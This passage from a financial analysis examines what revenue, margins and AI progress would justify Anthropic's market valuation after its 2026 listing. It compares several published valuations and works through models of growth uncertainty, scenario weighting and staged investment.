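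For comparison, Trefis' *Anthropic At $1 Trillion May Actually Be Cheap* (2026) puts the global software market at roughly $1 trillion a year. At the base-case margin, Anthropic would earn about $315 billion after tax, 1.7 times what Nvidia earned over the past year.

Someone who already has a revenue forecast can solve the same equation for the return. In October, Cape Fear Advisors did a similar calculation for someone buying Anthropic at a $2 trillion valuation. It assumed that after next year, Anthropic's revenue grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best ten years starting from $60 billion in revenue. If the third quarter's slowdown continues and next year's revenue is about $82 billion, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% on US government debt. If next year's revenue is about $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9% a year.

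Nearly all of that difference comes from the starting point. If next year's revenue is 2.35 times as high and the growth rate afterwards is the same, revenue a decade later is also 2.35 times as high, which adds about nine percentage points to the annual return. The higher estimate is generous, though, because Alphabet started from $60 billion in revenue, and sustaining the same pace from $193 billion would be much harder.

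A second reverse valuation looks far more favourable. Chan Ahn, quoted in an article on Webull, calculates that a $2 trillion valuation requires about $725 billion of revenue by 2036, or $950 billion if investors want 13% a year. Ahn assumes that 25% of revenue becomes free cash flow and that the company is then worth 25 times that cash flow. With those inputs the formula gives $830 billion and $1.09 trillion, so Ahn may be crediting cash earned before 2036 or counting slightly fewer years. The more important difference from Damodaran's valuation is the multiple of 25. At a 10% rate of return, it implies that cash flow grows 6% a year forever after 2036, which is faster than the world economy grows. The company needs less revenue in 2036 because Ahn assumes investors will still pay for later growth.

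### What the formula leaves out

The formula links today's price directly to the value of a mature company, so it ignores any shares the company issues or buys back, and any cash it takes in or pays out, in between. If Anthropic pays staff and raises money by issuing 2% more shares every year, it will have 22% more shares after ten years. The company then has to be worth 22% more for the original shareholders to get their return, and the revenue needed rises from $1.05 trillion to $1.28 trillion.

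The revenue Anthropic needs also depends on how much of its cash it spends. It had about $114 billion before the listing and expects to keep about $117 billion from it, for a total of roughly $230 billion. The base case in effect assumes that it spends all of this before it matures. If it could grow without spending any of it, the business would have to justify only $1.52 trillion of the company's price, and $0.91 trillion of revenue would be enough. If it spent all of it and soon had to raise as much again, the new investors would also want a 10% return, and the revenue needed would be about $1.19 trillion.

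The company might also fail before it matures. Damodaran notes that its promises to pay for compute expose it to default, and gives its bond rating as BB+, one step below investment grade. The cash makes default less likely for now. The formula can account for the risk of failure only through a higher r, which is a crude adjustment.

Phalippou's complaint that nobody can forecast the AI industry five years ahead also applies to the inputs of a reverse valuation. But Phalippou defends valuation in private equity, where a buyer with a business plan, a holding period and a target return works out the most it can pay. A reverse valuation is similar, and an investor can use it to reject a price without claiming to know what Anthropic is worth.

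### Damodaran's estimate and New Constructs' warning

After Anthropic filed its prospectus, Damodaran valued the company at $1.48 trillion, according to 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). His valuation assumes revenue of nearly $1 trillion by 2036, an operating margin of 27.5% and a cost of capital of 9.74%. That is about $82 for each of its 18 billion shares, a dollar below the price at which Anthropic sold shares three weeks later.

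The valuation also assumes that every $3 of extra yearly revenue takes $1 of investment. Growing from $68 billion to $1 trillion would then take about $310 billion over ten years. Anthropic has promised far more than that, roughly $900 billion, for compute and infrastructure, but most of that money will pay for computers that other companies own, so it will appear in Anthropic's accounts as a running cost rather than an investment. The assumption is reasonable if Anthropic keeps renting and if the rent and all other costs fit within the remaining 72.5% of revenue. Compute alone took 58% of revenue in the third quarter.

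Damodaran's estimates of revenue in 2036 range from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best, so the central estimate is very uncertain. It depends on what he calls a narrative about how large the AI market will become and how much of it Anthropic will win.

New Constructs, a firm that sells stock research, came to a very different conclusion in early October. Dina (2026) describes its three scenarios in *Research firm calls Anthropic the ‘most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*. To be worth $2 trillion, Anthropic would need a 10% after-tax margin immediately and revenue of $3.6 trillion in 2035, about 1.4 times the combined revenue of seven of the largest technology companies today. In the middle scenario, revenue grows 36% a year and the company is worth $1.1 trillion. In the lowest, growth slows to 20% a year from 2028, margins reach 20% over ten years, and the company is worth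 $144 billion, or about $8 a share.

The $3.6 trillion in revenue at a 10% margin and Damodaran's $1.2 trillion at a 30% margin both come to about $360 billion a year in after-tax profit. New Constructs expects thin margins because open models make it hard for closed ones to earn a profit. It concludes, "In short, we don't think Anthropic has a viable business." That judgment is about competition, so it could be right even if models improve as fast as anyone expects.

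New Constructs' figure of $144 billion is harder to defend. In that scenario Anthropic earns $89 billion after tax in 2035, which implies revenue of about $445 billion, more than twice Damodaran's worst case. Multiplying that profit by a k of 14.4 and discounting the result at 10% for nine years gives about $540 billion. To get $144 billion, New Constructs must be subtracting a great deal for losses and investment before 2035, or using harsher assumptions about the years after. Much of the gap may come from its starting point, since the report gives Anthropic's 2025 margin as minus 175%. If its model has margins rising slowly from there, it will include years of enormous losses, but the margin had already reached minus 3% by the third quarter of 2026.

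### The bullish cases

Some of the highest valuations of Anthropic are forecasts of what other people will pay. In *An early Anthropic backer predicts a $2.4 trillion IPO pop, topping SpaceX* (Tully, 2026), the backer expected the shares to soar because investors would feel they had to own them. This forecast may be a good guide to the first day of trading, but it isn't based on any assumption about revenue or profit.

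Others value a company by multiplying its current revenue. One investor quoted by Dina reasoned that a company growing 800% a year should sell for at least 30 times revenue, which would make Anthropic "a $3 trillion company". That valuation requires $100 billion of revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter run rate, the same multiple gives $2 trillion, and by then growth had fallen to about half the 800% used to justify the multiple. Dina also points out that Palantir and Nebius, two companies that investors associate with AI, have sold for about 55 times revenue this year. Anthropic was cheap by comparison, but all three could be too expensive.

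A third group looks ahead to 2028. Euronext's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast* describes investors who value the company at a multiple of that year's revenue and expect compute and staff to take a smaller share of revenue as it grows. Etzioni's similar calculator multiplies 2028 revenue by a profit margin and by the price investors pay for each dollar of profit. With revenue of $195 billion and a margin of 30%, a value of $1.75 trillion is 30 times profit. For a buyer at that price to earn 10% a year until then, the company would have to be worth 36 times profit in 2028.

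A valuation that stops at 2028 and uses a multiple of 30 or 36 still relies on an unstated long-range forecast, because a multiple that high makes sense only if profits keep growing quickly for many years afterwards. Damodaran's mature company is worth about 14 times its profit.

In slides from January 2026, the investment firm Coatue projected that Anthropic would have $18 billion of revenue that year and be worth $1.995 trillion in 2030 (Newcomer, 2026, *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030*). Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and its value briefly passed Coatue's 2030 figure on the first morning of trading. Anyone who bought at that moment and still trusted the projection would have expected no return for about four years.

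### The progress each valuation needs

These valuations don't specify how models' capabilities will develop, but the revenue they assume narrows the possibilities. If a developer charges a fifth of what a job now costs in staff time, as in the law firm example, it would have to do work that now costs about $5.25 trillion a year to earn $1.05 trillion in revenue. That is over 4% of the world economy's output, which Fortune (2026) gives as $120 trillion, and a single company would be doing all of that work. With a 30% margin, Anthropic would keep 6% of the work's current cost as profit.

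Programming alone probably couldn't supply so much work. Models would also have to become reliable at jobs whose results a computer can't check, where there is the least evidence of progress. Alternatively, Anthropic could do half as much work at twice the price, which would require less capable models but a much stronger market position.

| Valuation | Revenue and margin | Capability path | Profit capture |
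|---|---|---|---|
| Damodaran, $1.48tn | Nearly $1tn in 2036, 27.5% | Fast growth for several more years, reaching most office work | High, despite open models and rivals |
| New Constructs, $144bn | About $445bn in 2035, 20% | Slower growth, or a plateau while use spreads | Low for most of the decade |
| Ahn, $2tn | $725bn in 2036, 25% in cash | Growth that still has far to go in 2036 | High and lasting |
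| Investors using 2028 revenue, about $2tn | $190bn to $200bn in 2028, margins rising | Fast growth to 2028 and well beyond | Rising as costs fall |

The entries for capability and profit capture are inferences, and other combinations could produce the same revenue. For example, New Constructs' lowest scenario could also occur if models improved very fast but every developer shared the progress, and prices fell almost as quickly as use grew. A $144 billion valuation for Anthropic would therefore not be enough to show whether the models had improved less than expected or competition had been strong.

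### Pricing every company to win

Each valuation so far considers one company on its own. Damodaran has long argued that this approach can misprice a whole sector even when every separate forecast is plausible, an error known as the big market delusion. In his account, a big market excites founders and investors because large sales could bring large profits, so many companies enter at once. Each company's investors then price it as a likely winner, without allowing enough for its competitors.

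Suppose AI revenue reaches $3 trillion in ten years, with an after-tax margin of 20%. At the same 10% rate and k of 14.4, all the companies together are worth about $3.3 trillion today. Now suppose there are five companies, and the investors in each expect it to take 40% of the market. Each forecast is plausible by itself, but the five add up to 200%, so the investors together pay $6.7 trillion for businesses worth half that. Even if the market grows exactly as they all predicted, they will have overpaid as a group, though anyone who bought a company that did take 40% will have paid a fair price.

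The market sizes that companies and bankers cite overlap in the same way, because a customer who pays one developer to do a job won't pay another to do it as well. Fortune reports that Anthropic has pointed investors to a market of about $30 trillion a year, while bankers for SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, estimated $22 trillion for its AI business, a figure Damodaran called "more hallucination than estimate". Such figures describe what a company would earn if it captured every sale, and nobody offers them as forecasts.

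In August he applied his reverse valuation to the sector. *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* assumes a combined price of $5 trillion for all companies that sell AI products and services, and a blended margin of 20%. It finds that they would need $5 trillion of yearly revenue in ten years, or more than $8 trillion in fifteen. These results imply a k of about 13, slightly lower than for Anthropic. The market is now perhaps $250 billion a year. Azhar estimated it at $175 billion at June's rate, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have grown a lot since. To reach $5 trillion in ten years, revenue would have to rise twentyfold, or 35% a year.

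This is a demanding figure, but it doesn't prove that investors have counted the same customers twice. Anthropic's $1.05 trillion would be about a fifth of a $5 trillion market, and its run rate is already more than a quarter of today's market. If the market gets that big, Anthropic's price doesn't depend on driving out its rivals. If the market reached only $2.5 trillion, Anthropic would need 42% of it, and the argument that investors have double-counted customers would be much stronger. Settling this would require adding up the AI revenue that every company's price assumes, which is difficult for Google and SpaceX because each has a single share price that covers its AI and all its other businesses.

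Bulls reply that the comparison with today's market is misleading because that market is mostly software. Trefis argues that headcount and technology budgets limit what companies spend on software, whereas AI now does work they used to pay lawyers, analysts and engineers to do. Such work costs many trillions of dollars a year, so on this view $5 trillion of revenue would be a modest share of existing spending.

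The reply is a good answer to anyone who treats the software market as a limit on AI revenue, but it is less reassuring once price is considered. If AI does work for a fifth of what it costs now, $5 trillion of revenue means taking over work that currently costs $25 trillion, about 21% of world output. At half the present cost, AI would need to take over only $10 trillion of work, but developers can charge that much only if competition doesn't force prices down. AI could also do jobs that nobody buys today because people are too expensive, such as checking every contract a company has ever signed. That spending would come on top of existing wages, though customers are likely to pay little for work they have so far done without.

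Damodaran observes that the futures with the largest AI market are also those where many people lose well-paid jobs. He expects political campaigns for rules that preserve human jobs, for continued pay for displaced workers, and perhaps for special taxes on income from AI. If such measures cut the sector's after-tax margin from 20% to 15%, the revenue needed to justify $5 trillion would rise to about $6.7 trillion.

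## How uncertainty about progress changes a company's value

Damodaran's estimates of Anthropic's revenue in 2036 range from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. Such wide uncertainty can sometimes justify paying more for a company's shares, though most people would take it as a reason to pay less. Finance scholars have used uncertainty to defend the share prices of the dot-com boom. Whether their argument works for an AI company depends on what investors are unsure about.

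### Why doubt about growth can raise a price

Analysts value cash that grows at a constant rate g forever by dividing next year's amount by (r − g), where r is the discount rate. For a share with a price of P and a dividend of D next year, that gives

P ÷ D = 1 ÷ (r − g)

The Gordon growth model values a share at its next annual dividend divided by r − g, where r is the return investors require and g is the dividend's constant growth rate. The model works only if g is below r. If r is 10% and g is 5%, the share is worth 20 times that dividend. The multiple rises to 100 if growth is 9%, but falls only to 11 if growth is 1%. An investor who thinks those two rates are equally likely should therefore pay about 56 times the dividend, the average of the two multiples, even though expected growth is still 5%. This property is called convexity. An increase in growth adds more value than an equal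 decrease removes, so uncertainty about growth raises the share's value even when expected growth stays the same.

The effect depends heavily on how far apart the possible growth rates are. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out*, which works through the same numbers, finds that an even chance of 4% or 6% growth gives a ratio of only 20.8, compared with 56 for an even chance of 1% or 9%. It also finds that raising the chance of 1% growth from 50% to 60% cuts the ratio from 56 to 47, so a modest change of opinion would lower the price by 16%.

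Uncertainty about growth adds less to the price when the discount rate is higher. At 12%, a company with an even chance of 1% or 9% growth is worth 21 times its dividend, compared with 14 times if 5% growth were certain. Uncertainty raises the price by about half, whereas at 10% it nearly tripled it.

Pastor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, use a more dramatic example to answer people who thought internet share prices could be justified only by impossible growth. A share sells for 50 times its dividend, and investors want a return of 20% a year. If they know the growth rate, it has to be 18% to justify that price. If every rate within a range is equally likely, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 4 percentage points, expected growth of 13.06% is enough.

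### How much of that value comes from the extremes

A range with that average and standard deviation runs from 6.13% to 19.99%. At the top of the range, which is almost equal to the 20% discount rate, the formula gives a ratio of more than 7,000. Growth rates above 19% have a 7% probability but account for 62% of the share's value. Treating every growth rate above 19% as 19% would lower expected growth by less than 0.05 percentage points but cut the ratio from 50 to 26.

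The table keeps expected growth at 13.06% and changes only the spread.

| Standard deviation of growth | Price ÷ dividend |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4 |
| 2 points | 15.8 |
| 3 points | 18.7 |
| 3.9 points | 32 |
| 4 points | 50 |
| 4.01 points | No finite answer |

A difference of a tenth of a percentage point in the spread of a company's long-run growth changes the price here by more than a third, and nobody can estimate the spread that precisely. In the last row, the range includes growth rates above the discount rate, so the discounted sum of future dividends is infinite. Pastor and Veronesi acknowledge in an appendix that the method works only if investors rule out such rates.

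No real company could keep growing at 19% a year, because a $1 billion dividend growing at that rate would exceed the present output of the whole world within 70 years. The example shows that uncertainty can raise a price, but it greatly exaggerates how much. A fair test needs a model in which exceptional growth ends.

### The Nasdaq in 2000

Pastor and Veronesi build a valuation model for the Nasdaq, the American stock exchange where most internet companies listed. They use the ratio of a company's market value to its book value, which is the shareholders' equity in its accounts, because many technology companies paid no dividends. Nasdaq companies may earn more on their book value than other companies do, but investors don't know how much more. In the model, new competition eventually wipes out the extra profit. This can happen at any time, but takes 20 years on average.

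At the market's peak on 10 March 2000, Nasdaq companies sold for 8.55 times book value. Suppose investors expected these companies to earn an extra 3 percentage points of profit a year, and wanted shares in general to return 3 points more than safe investments. If investors had been certain of the extra profit, the valuation model would give a ratio of only 4.87. It gives 8.55 if the standard deviation of the extra profit is 3.38 points.

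Some amount of uncertainty will always fit a high price, so the calculation needs an independent check. Pastor and Veronesi use volatility, because prices should swing more when investors are less sure. The model gives yearly volatility of about 47% with 3.38 points of uncertainty and 25% with none. Actual volatility was 41% to 47%, depending on the period. The check is useful but can't rule out a speculative mania, which would also raise both prices and volatility.

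The model fits some individual companies less well. Yahoo's price required roughly a 1 in 152 chance that the company would be more profitable over the next 12 years than Microsoft had been over the previous 12, which seems reasonable. But the model can match both the prices and the volatility of Amazon and Priceline only if investors expected about 10 extra points of profit a year from companies that were making huge losses.

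Arguments over the dot-com boom use the word "bubble" in two senses. It can mean a long rise in prices followed by a sharp fall. The boom was a bubble in that sense, since the Nasdaq index rose from 1,114 in August 1996 to over 5,000 in March 2000 and was back at 1,114 in October 2002. The word can also mean that prices exceeded what the companies were worth on the information available at the time. Pastor and Veronesi dispute only this second claim. In their account, prices fell because profits did. Nasdaq profitability dropped from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000. They estimate that this should have cut the price-to-book ratio from 6.9 to 3.4, close to the actual figure of 3.5.

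They argue that the prices can be explained without irrationality, not that investors were wholly rational. Even if they're right, someone who bought at the top could have paid a reasonable price and then seen it fall by more than three quarters.

### Uncertain growth and uncertain profit

For AI companies, it is more realistic to assume that uncertain growth lasts ten years than that it lasts forever. Anthropic's revenue is now about $68 billion a year. If it grows 32% a year for ten years, it will reach $1.09 trillion. If growth is equally likely to be 22% or 42% a year for the whole decade, revenue will reach either $0.50 trillion or $2.27 trillion, for an average of $1.38 trillion. The uncertainty therefore raises expected revenue by 27%. With a 30% margin and the other inputs of the reverse valuation, the company's value rises from $1.82 trillion to $2.30 trillion.

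Suppose instead that the investor is unsure about the final profit. A 32% growth rate and a 30% margin give a profit of $328 billion. If the investor thinks $149 billion and $506 billion are equally likely, the average is still $328 billion and the company is still worth $1.82 trillion. Doubling the distance between the two figures while keeping the same average would not change the company's value, because value is proportional to final profit.

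The two investors have the same bad case, since 22% growth also leads to a profit of $149 billion. They differ only over the good case, a profit of $680 billion for the first and $506 billion for the second. So in practice, "uncertainty raises value" means that the best outcomes are further above the middle than the worst ones are below it. An investor who cites convexity should be able to explain where the extra $174 billion of profit would come from.

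We have some reason to expect that shape for AI. Time horizons grow exponentially, so a small difference in doubling times produces a very large difference in capability after several years. But profit can't grow as freely. If Anthropic's revenue grew 52% a year for ten years, it would reach about $4.5 trillion, nearly 4% of present world output. Customers' budgets, rivals and governments would all limit growth long before then.

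Uncertainty about which company will win does not raise the total value of the industry. Suppose everyone knows that one of five developers will earn $500 billion a year and the others nothing. If each has an equal chance, each is worth a fifth of what the winner would be worth, so together they are worth the same as if the winner were known. Only uncertainty about how much the winner will earn can make the whole group worth more.

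### New shares, failure and competition

Convexity benefits existing shareholders less if fast growth requires selling many new shares. In this example, the faster the company grows, the more shares it sells to fund that growth.

| Revenue growth | New shares each year | Revenue after ten years | Revenue per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | None | 7.3 times | 7.3 times |
| 32% | 4% | 16.1 times | 10.8 times |
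| 42% | 8% | 33.3 times | 15.4 times |

If the top and bottom rows are equally likely, average revenue is 27% higher than in the middle row, but revenue per share is only 5% higher. Pastor and Veronesi note that issuing new shares can instead make a company's value more convex, if the company raises money when its prospects are good and pays out more when they are poor. That holds when the new money earns unusually high profits, so it doesn't apply to an AI developer that has to keep raising money just to match its rivals' training runs.

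Beltratti and Bezzecchi (2026), in *AI, the market, and the value of possible worlds*, treat a share as an option on what the company might become, so a wider range of possible futures makes it more valuable. Shareholders gain if the company does well, but they don't have to cover debts it can't pay. Suppose a business is equally likely to be worth $500 billion more than it owes or $100 billion less. An owner who had to cover the shortfall would value it at $200 billion. The shares can't be worth less than zero, so together they are worth $250 billion. The extra $50 billion is the expected loss to creditors and suppliers, who would not be paid in full in the bad case. Someone who owns shares in both an AI developer and the cloud company it owes money to therefore gains nothing from the developer's shareholders being protected.

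A company can also fail before a good outcome arrives. If it has a 3% chance of failing each year, it has a 74% chance of surviving ten years. That lowers its value by 26%, which more than cancels the 27% gain from uncertain growth. Cash therefore matters more to a developer with volatile prospects than a formula based on average growth implies.

Competition reduces how much uncertainty about growth adds to a company's value, because most of the benefit of high growth comes late. Pastor and Veronesi assume that unusual profits last 20 years on average for the Nasdaq and 15 years for a single company. They also assume that competition is equally likely to arrive in any year, so a company with a 15-year average has a 51% chance of still earning unusual profits after ten years. With a three-year average, the chance is under 4%. Open models now catch up with the best closed ones within months.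 A developer may still keep its customers for years, but if it can't, uncertainty about AI's long-run growth adds much less to its value.

### When the risk spreads to the whole economy

We have so far held the discount rate fixed. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) argues that the rate should rise as a new technology spreads. At first only a few small companies use the technology, and nobody knows how productive it is. If it fails, investors who own many kinds of shares lose little, so they don't demand a higher return. As evidence builds that the technology works, the whole economy becomes more likely to adopt it. Once that happens, disappointing productivity would hurt nearly every company at once. Investors can't avoid this risk by owning many kinds of shares, so they demand a higher return.

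In the 2009 model, uncertainty enters the logarithm of the new companies' price-to-book ratio through one term:

- ½ × A²σ² if the economy will never adopt the technology
- (½ − γ) × A²σ² once the economy adopts it

σ is the uncertainty about the technology's productivity, A depends on how long the technology will be in use, and γ is investors' aversion to risk. With γ at 4, the value in the main version of the model, the multiplier changes from +0.5 to −3.5. Uncertainty that used to raise the price now lowers it, and the effect is seven times as strong.

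Good news about the technology therefore raises expected profits, but it also brings economy-wide adoption closer, which raises the discount rate. Suppose expected dividend growth rises from 5% to 6% while the discount rate rises from 10% to 12%. Under the Gordon formula, the price falls from 20 times the dividend to under 17, despite the faster growth.

Pástor and Veronesi simulate this economy 50,000 times. When the economy adopts the technology, which happens in about 2% of cases, the price-to-book ratio of the new companies typically rises and then falls, as in a bubble. Investors in the model never expect this fall, because the pattern appears only when someone looks back and picks out the technologies that succeeded. As evidence, they show that the Nasdaq's sensitivity to the rest of the market doubled between 1997 and 2002. The sensitivity of American railway shares also rose sharply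 in the 1850s and dropped right after 1857, while share prices fell before and during that year.

Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) apply this model to AI in *The AI boom*, a post on the European Central Bank's blog. They conclude that share prices are likely to fall whether or not today's prices are rational. They add that nobody can know when, and that prices might first rise so far that they would still be above today's level after the fall.

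The rational half of that conclusion now looks weak. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) reran the 2009 model using its original code. In the simple version, the economy can adopt the new technology only on one fixed date. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from never adopting to adopting immediately, so the discount rate jumps and prices drop. Pástor and Veronesi also solved a more realistic version in which the economy can adopt at any time, but reported only price-to-book ratios for it. Gutierrez and Ready show that share prices in that version rise steadily, and that the ratio falls because book value grows even faster.

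If adoption of a new technology raises the discount rate, share prices should fall while profits are still improving. Gutierrez and Ready don't find this pattern in the dot-com crash, when prices and profitability fell together. For AI companies, prices and profitability were rising together up to the end of 2025, although a survey they cite found that about 70% of firms were already bringing AI into their work. They think a higher discount rate caused by adoption is unlikely to be the reason if AI shares do crash.

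Advisor Perspectives predicts that AI companies' multiples, the ratios of price to profit or book value, will fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. This prediction still holds because it follows from convexity alone. In the example with a ratio of 50, suppose investors suddenly learned the true growth rate. There is an 86% chance that it would be below 18%, and the ratio would then fall. In the other 14% of cases the ratio would rise, sometimes enormously, which is why 50 was a fair ratio beforehand. Most companies with uncertain prospects should therefore see their multiples fall even if investors priced them correctly.

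*Technological Growth and Asset Pricing* gives another reason why a young company's valuation multiple drops as it invests. Part of the company's value comes from investments it may make later, and when it makes them, those opportunities become ordinary assets.

A company's shares can trade at a lower multiple of earnings without falling in price. Andersson and colleagues report that Nvidia's share price has risen twentyfold since 2022, yet CEIBS's *AI Bubble* puts it at only about 18 times expected earnings in October 2026. Profits had grown enough to support most of the rise.

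### Shares as insurance against AI

The 2009 model assumes that AI's success makes the typical investor richer. If it instead makes that investor poorer, the argument about discount rates reverses. Someone who might lose their job to AI has a reason to own an asset that would gain value if that happened, and may accept a lower return on it, just as people buy house insurance even though it loses them money on average.

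Chen (2026) turns this into a valuation in *Hedging the Singularity*. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and most of an appendix, and AI agents produced the rest from an outline. Chen acknowledges in the preface that a result about households blocking AI development is wrong as stated. The error doesn't affect the share prices, which come from a separate, fairly simple calculation.

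In the model, each year brings a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity. If one occurs, total consumption rises by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, leaving the household with 25% less than before. Dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level at AI companies and 1.2 times at other companies. At the model's level of risk aversion, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to a household after such a loss.

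| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price ÷ dividend, AI shares | Price ÷ dividend, other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, with a 20% risk that it causes extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 |

If the chance of a leap in AI is 1% a year, AI shares are worth twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. Part of this premium exists because AI dividends would grow faster. If a dollar were worth the same to households before and after the leap, AI shares would be worth about 11.8 times their dividends and other shares about 9.7 times, a gap of 22%. Most of the rest of the premium comes from the value of AI shares as insurance. The possibility of extinction reduces the premium because insurance has no value if nobody survives to collect it.

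The argument holds only if households have no better insurance. In the model, they can't buy shares in private AI companies, whose owners receive much of the gain. If they could, the premium would largely disappear. Anthropic's listing has therefore slightly weakened the case for a premium on other AI shares. Generous public support for displaced workers would weaken it further.

The insurance also depends on whether listed AI companies would collect the profits. If competition passed the gains to customers, a worker who lost a job to AI might also hold shares that had done badly. And most shares belong to wealthy people, who depend less on wages than the household in the model. The insurance motive could plausibly raise share prices somewhat, but Chen doesn't establish that it explains current prices.

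### A valuation over three paths

An investor can write down a few distinct futures and value the company in each, instead of relying on one growth rate and its spread. The illustrative figures below are for a large AI developer and use the earlier assumptions of a 10% discount rate, ten years to maturity and a mature company worth 14.4 times its after-tax profit.

| Path | Revenue in ten years | After-tax margin | Value today | Weight |
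|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress with a lasting lead | $2tn | 30% | $3.33tn | 40% |
| Progress with strong competition | $1tn | 10% | $0.56tn | 35% |
| Plateau | $300bn | 15% | $0.25tn | 25% |
| Weighted average | | | $1.59tn | |

For the first path, the profit is $600 billion. Multiplying it by 14.4 gives $8.64 trillion, and dividing that by 1.10¹⁰ gives $3.33 trillion. The weighted average is close to what investors paid for Anthropic at its listing, but because the weights are invented, this isn't evidence that the price was right.

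The first path, a lasting lead, supplies 84% of the value. There is a 60% chance that the company follows one of the other two paths and turns out to be worth about a third of $1.59 trillion or less. An investor could therefore be right to pay $1.59 trillion and still be more likely than not to regret it. Errors in the estimate for the first path also change the average far more than errors in the estimate for the last. The average would fall by $0.44 trillion if the margin with a lasting lead were 20% instead of 30%, but by only $0.06 trillion if a plateau made the shares worthless.

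The average of the three paths already accounts for convexity because it includes the full value of a best case far above the others. Adding a premium because "uncertainty is valuable" would count that outcome twice.

The weights combine two judgments, that progress has a 75% chance of continuing and that, if it does, the company has a 53% chance of keeping its lead.

| Change | Lasting lead | Strong competition | Plateau | Value |
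|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 35% | 25% | $1.59tn |
| Chance of progress rises to 90% | 48% | 42% | 10% | $1.86tn |
| Chance of a lead, given progress, rises to 70% | 52.5% | 22.5% | 25% | $1.94tn |

In this example, each extra percentage point on the chance of progress adds about $18 billion to the company's value, and each extra point on the chance of keeping the lead adds about $21 billion. An investor who is certain that progress will continue but unsure who will lead would value the company at $2.04 trillion, or at $0.56 trillion if they expected strong competition. Investors spend a great deal of time judging whether progress will continue, but for a single developer, the chance of keeping the lead deserves at least as much attention.

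The two judgments may also be connected. Faster progress makes a lead of a few months more valuable, but it also raises the cost of training and gives rivals more chances to overtake the leader. The table also leaves out the cash a developer spends along the way. If progress plateaued, a developer with large compute contracts might need to sell shares cheaply to pay for computers it no longer needed.

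### Where plateau risk belongs

Many investors deal with the chance of a plateau by raising the discount rate. This can work if their profit forecast leaves out the plateau. In the example, average profit across the two paths with progress is $367 billion, which is worth $2.04 trillion at a 10% discount rate. Raising the rate to about 12.8% lowers the value to $1.59 trillion, the same as in the three-path calculation, which gives a plateau a 25% weight.

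Weighting scenarios by probability and also raising the discount rate counts the same risk twice. An investor who gives a plateau a 25% probability and then discounts at 12.8% "because progress might stop" gets a value of $1.24 trillion, which is $0.35 trillion too low. Probability weights are the clearer method because two people who disagree about how likely a plateau is can compare 15% with 25%. If they compare discount rates of 11.6% and 12.8% instead, it is harder to see what they disagree about.

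The discount rate should still reflect how much the company's bad outcomes coincide with bad outcomes across the economy. If a plateau would also cause large losses for chip makers, cloud providers and pension funds, investors may reasonably want more than 10% for bearing that risk, even after giving a plateau its proper weight in the forecast. This is the economy-wide risk in the 2009 model. Chen's insurance argument could lower the rate. Neither argument justifies raising the rate merely because the forecast might be wrong.

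### How news should move the weights

News changes these weights by the same rule as it changes an investor's trust in rival forecasters. Paths on which the news was more likely gain weight, and the others lose it. For example, suppose a year of unusually slow growth in time horizons has a 20% chance on either path with progress and a 40% chance on the path to a plateau. After such a year, the weight on a plateau rises from 25% to 40%.

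Suppose instead that rivals match the company's best model within two months, and that this is twice as likely on the path with strong competition as on either of the others.

| News | Lasting lead | Strong competition | Plateau | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 35% | 25% | $1.59tn |
| A slow year for time horizons | 32% | 28% | 40% | $1.32tn |
| Rivals catch up within two months | 29.6% | 51.9% | 18.5% | $1.32tn |

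Both pieces of news lower the company's value by 17%, but the second raises the chance of continued progress from 75% to over 81%. A rival's impressive new model can therefore lower the company's value even when it is evidence that AI will keep improving.

A year without a slowdown should lower the weight on a plateau from 25% to 20% and raise the value to $1.68 trillion. A slow year, which has a 25% chance, would lower the value to $1.32 trillion. The average of the two possible results is 0.25 × 1.32 + 0.75 × 1.68, or $1.59 trillion, which equals the investor's current estimate. The two figures must match if the investor's beliefs are consistent, so an investor who expects to be more pessimistic next year should lower the estimate now.

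### Building in stages and waiting

A company can also respond to news, and a single forecast leaves out the value of this flexibility. Suppose a developer can build a data centre now for $100 billion. There is a 40% chance that demand will be strong and the centre will be worth $200 billion. Otherwise it will be worth $30 billion. The expected value is $98 billion, which is less than the cost, so the developer should not build it.

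Suppose it could instead spend $20 billion on the site and power supply, wait a year to see how demand develops, and then either spend another $90 billion to finish or sell the site for $6 billion. The plan costs $10 billion more in total if the developer completes it. But its value is

−20 + [0.4 × (200 − 90) + 0.6 × 6] ÷ 1.10 = $23 billion

A project that would have lost $2 billion on average is now worth doing, because the developer can stop when demand is weak and avoid most of the loss. This is the other way uncertainty can raise value, but it requires that the developer really can stop. Anthropic's ability to do so depends on how many of its compute contracts it can cancel, postpone or pass to someone else.

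Delay makes the finished centre less valuable when rivals are building too. If a one-year delay reduced its value from $200 billion to about $130 billion, the staged plan would be no better than building at once. Waiting can easily reduce the value by that much in a race where the leader wins most of the customers. Developers that commit early may be taking a sensible gamble, though they give up the chance to change their minds.

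In *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model*, Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026) propose valuing an AI company by listing the milestones it has to pass, giving each a separate probability, and adding the value of the options to postpone, expand or abandon the next step. They argue that ordinary valuations hide all these judgments in one growth rate, so analysts who disagree can't find out why. They tested the method on a single energy software company, which shows that an analyst can carry it out but not that it predicts prices well. The method also adds the value of the options to an ordinary discounted cash flow valuation, so the analyst will count success twice if that valuation already assumes that the company passes its milestones.

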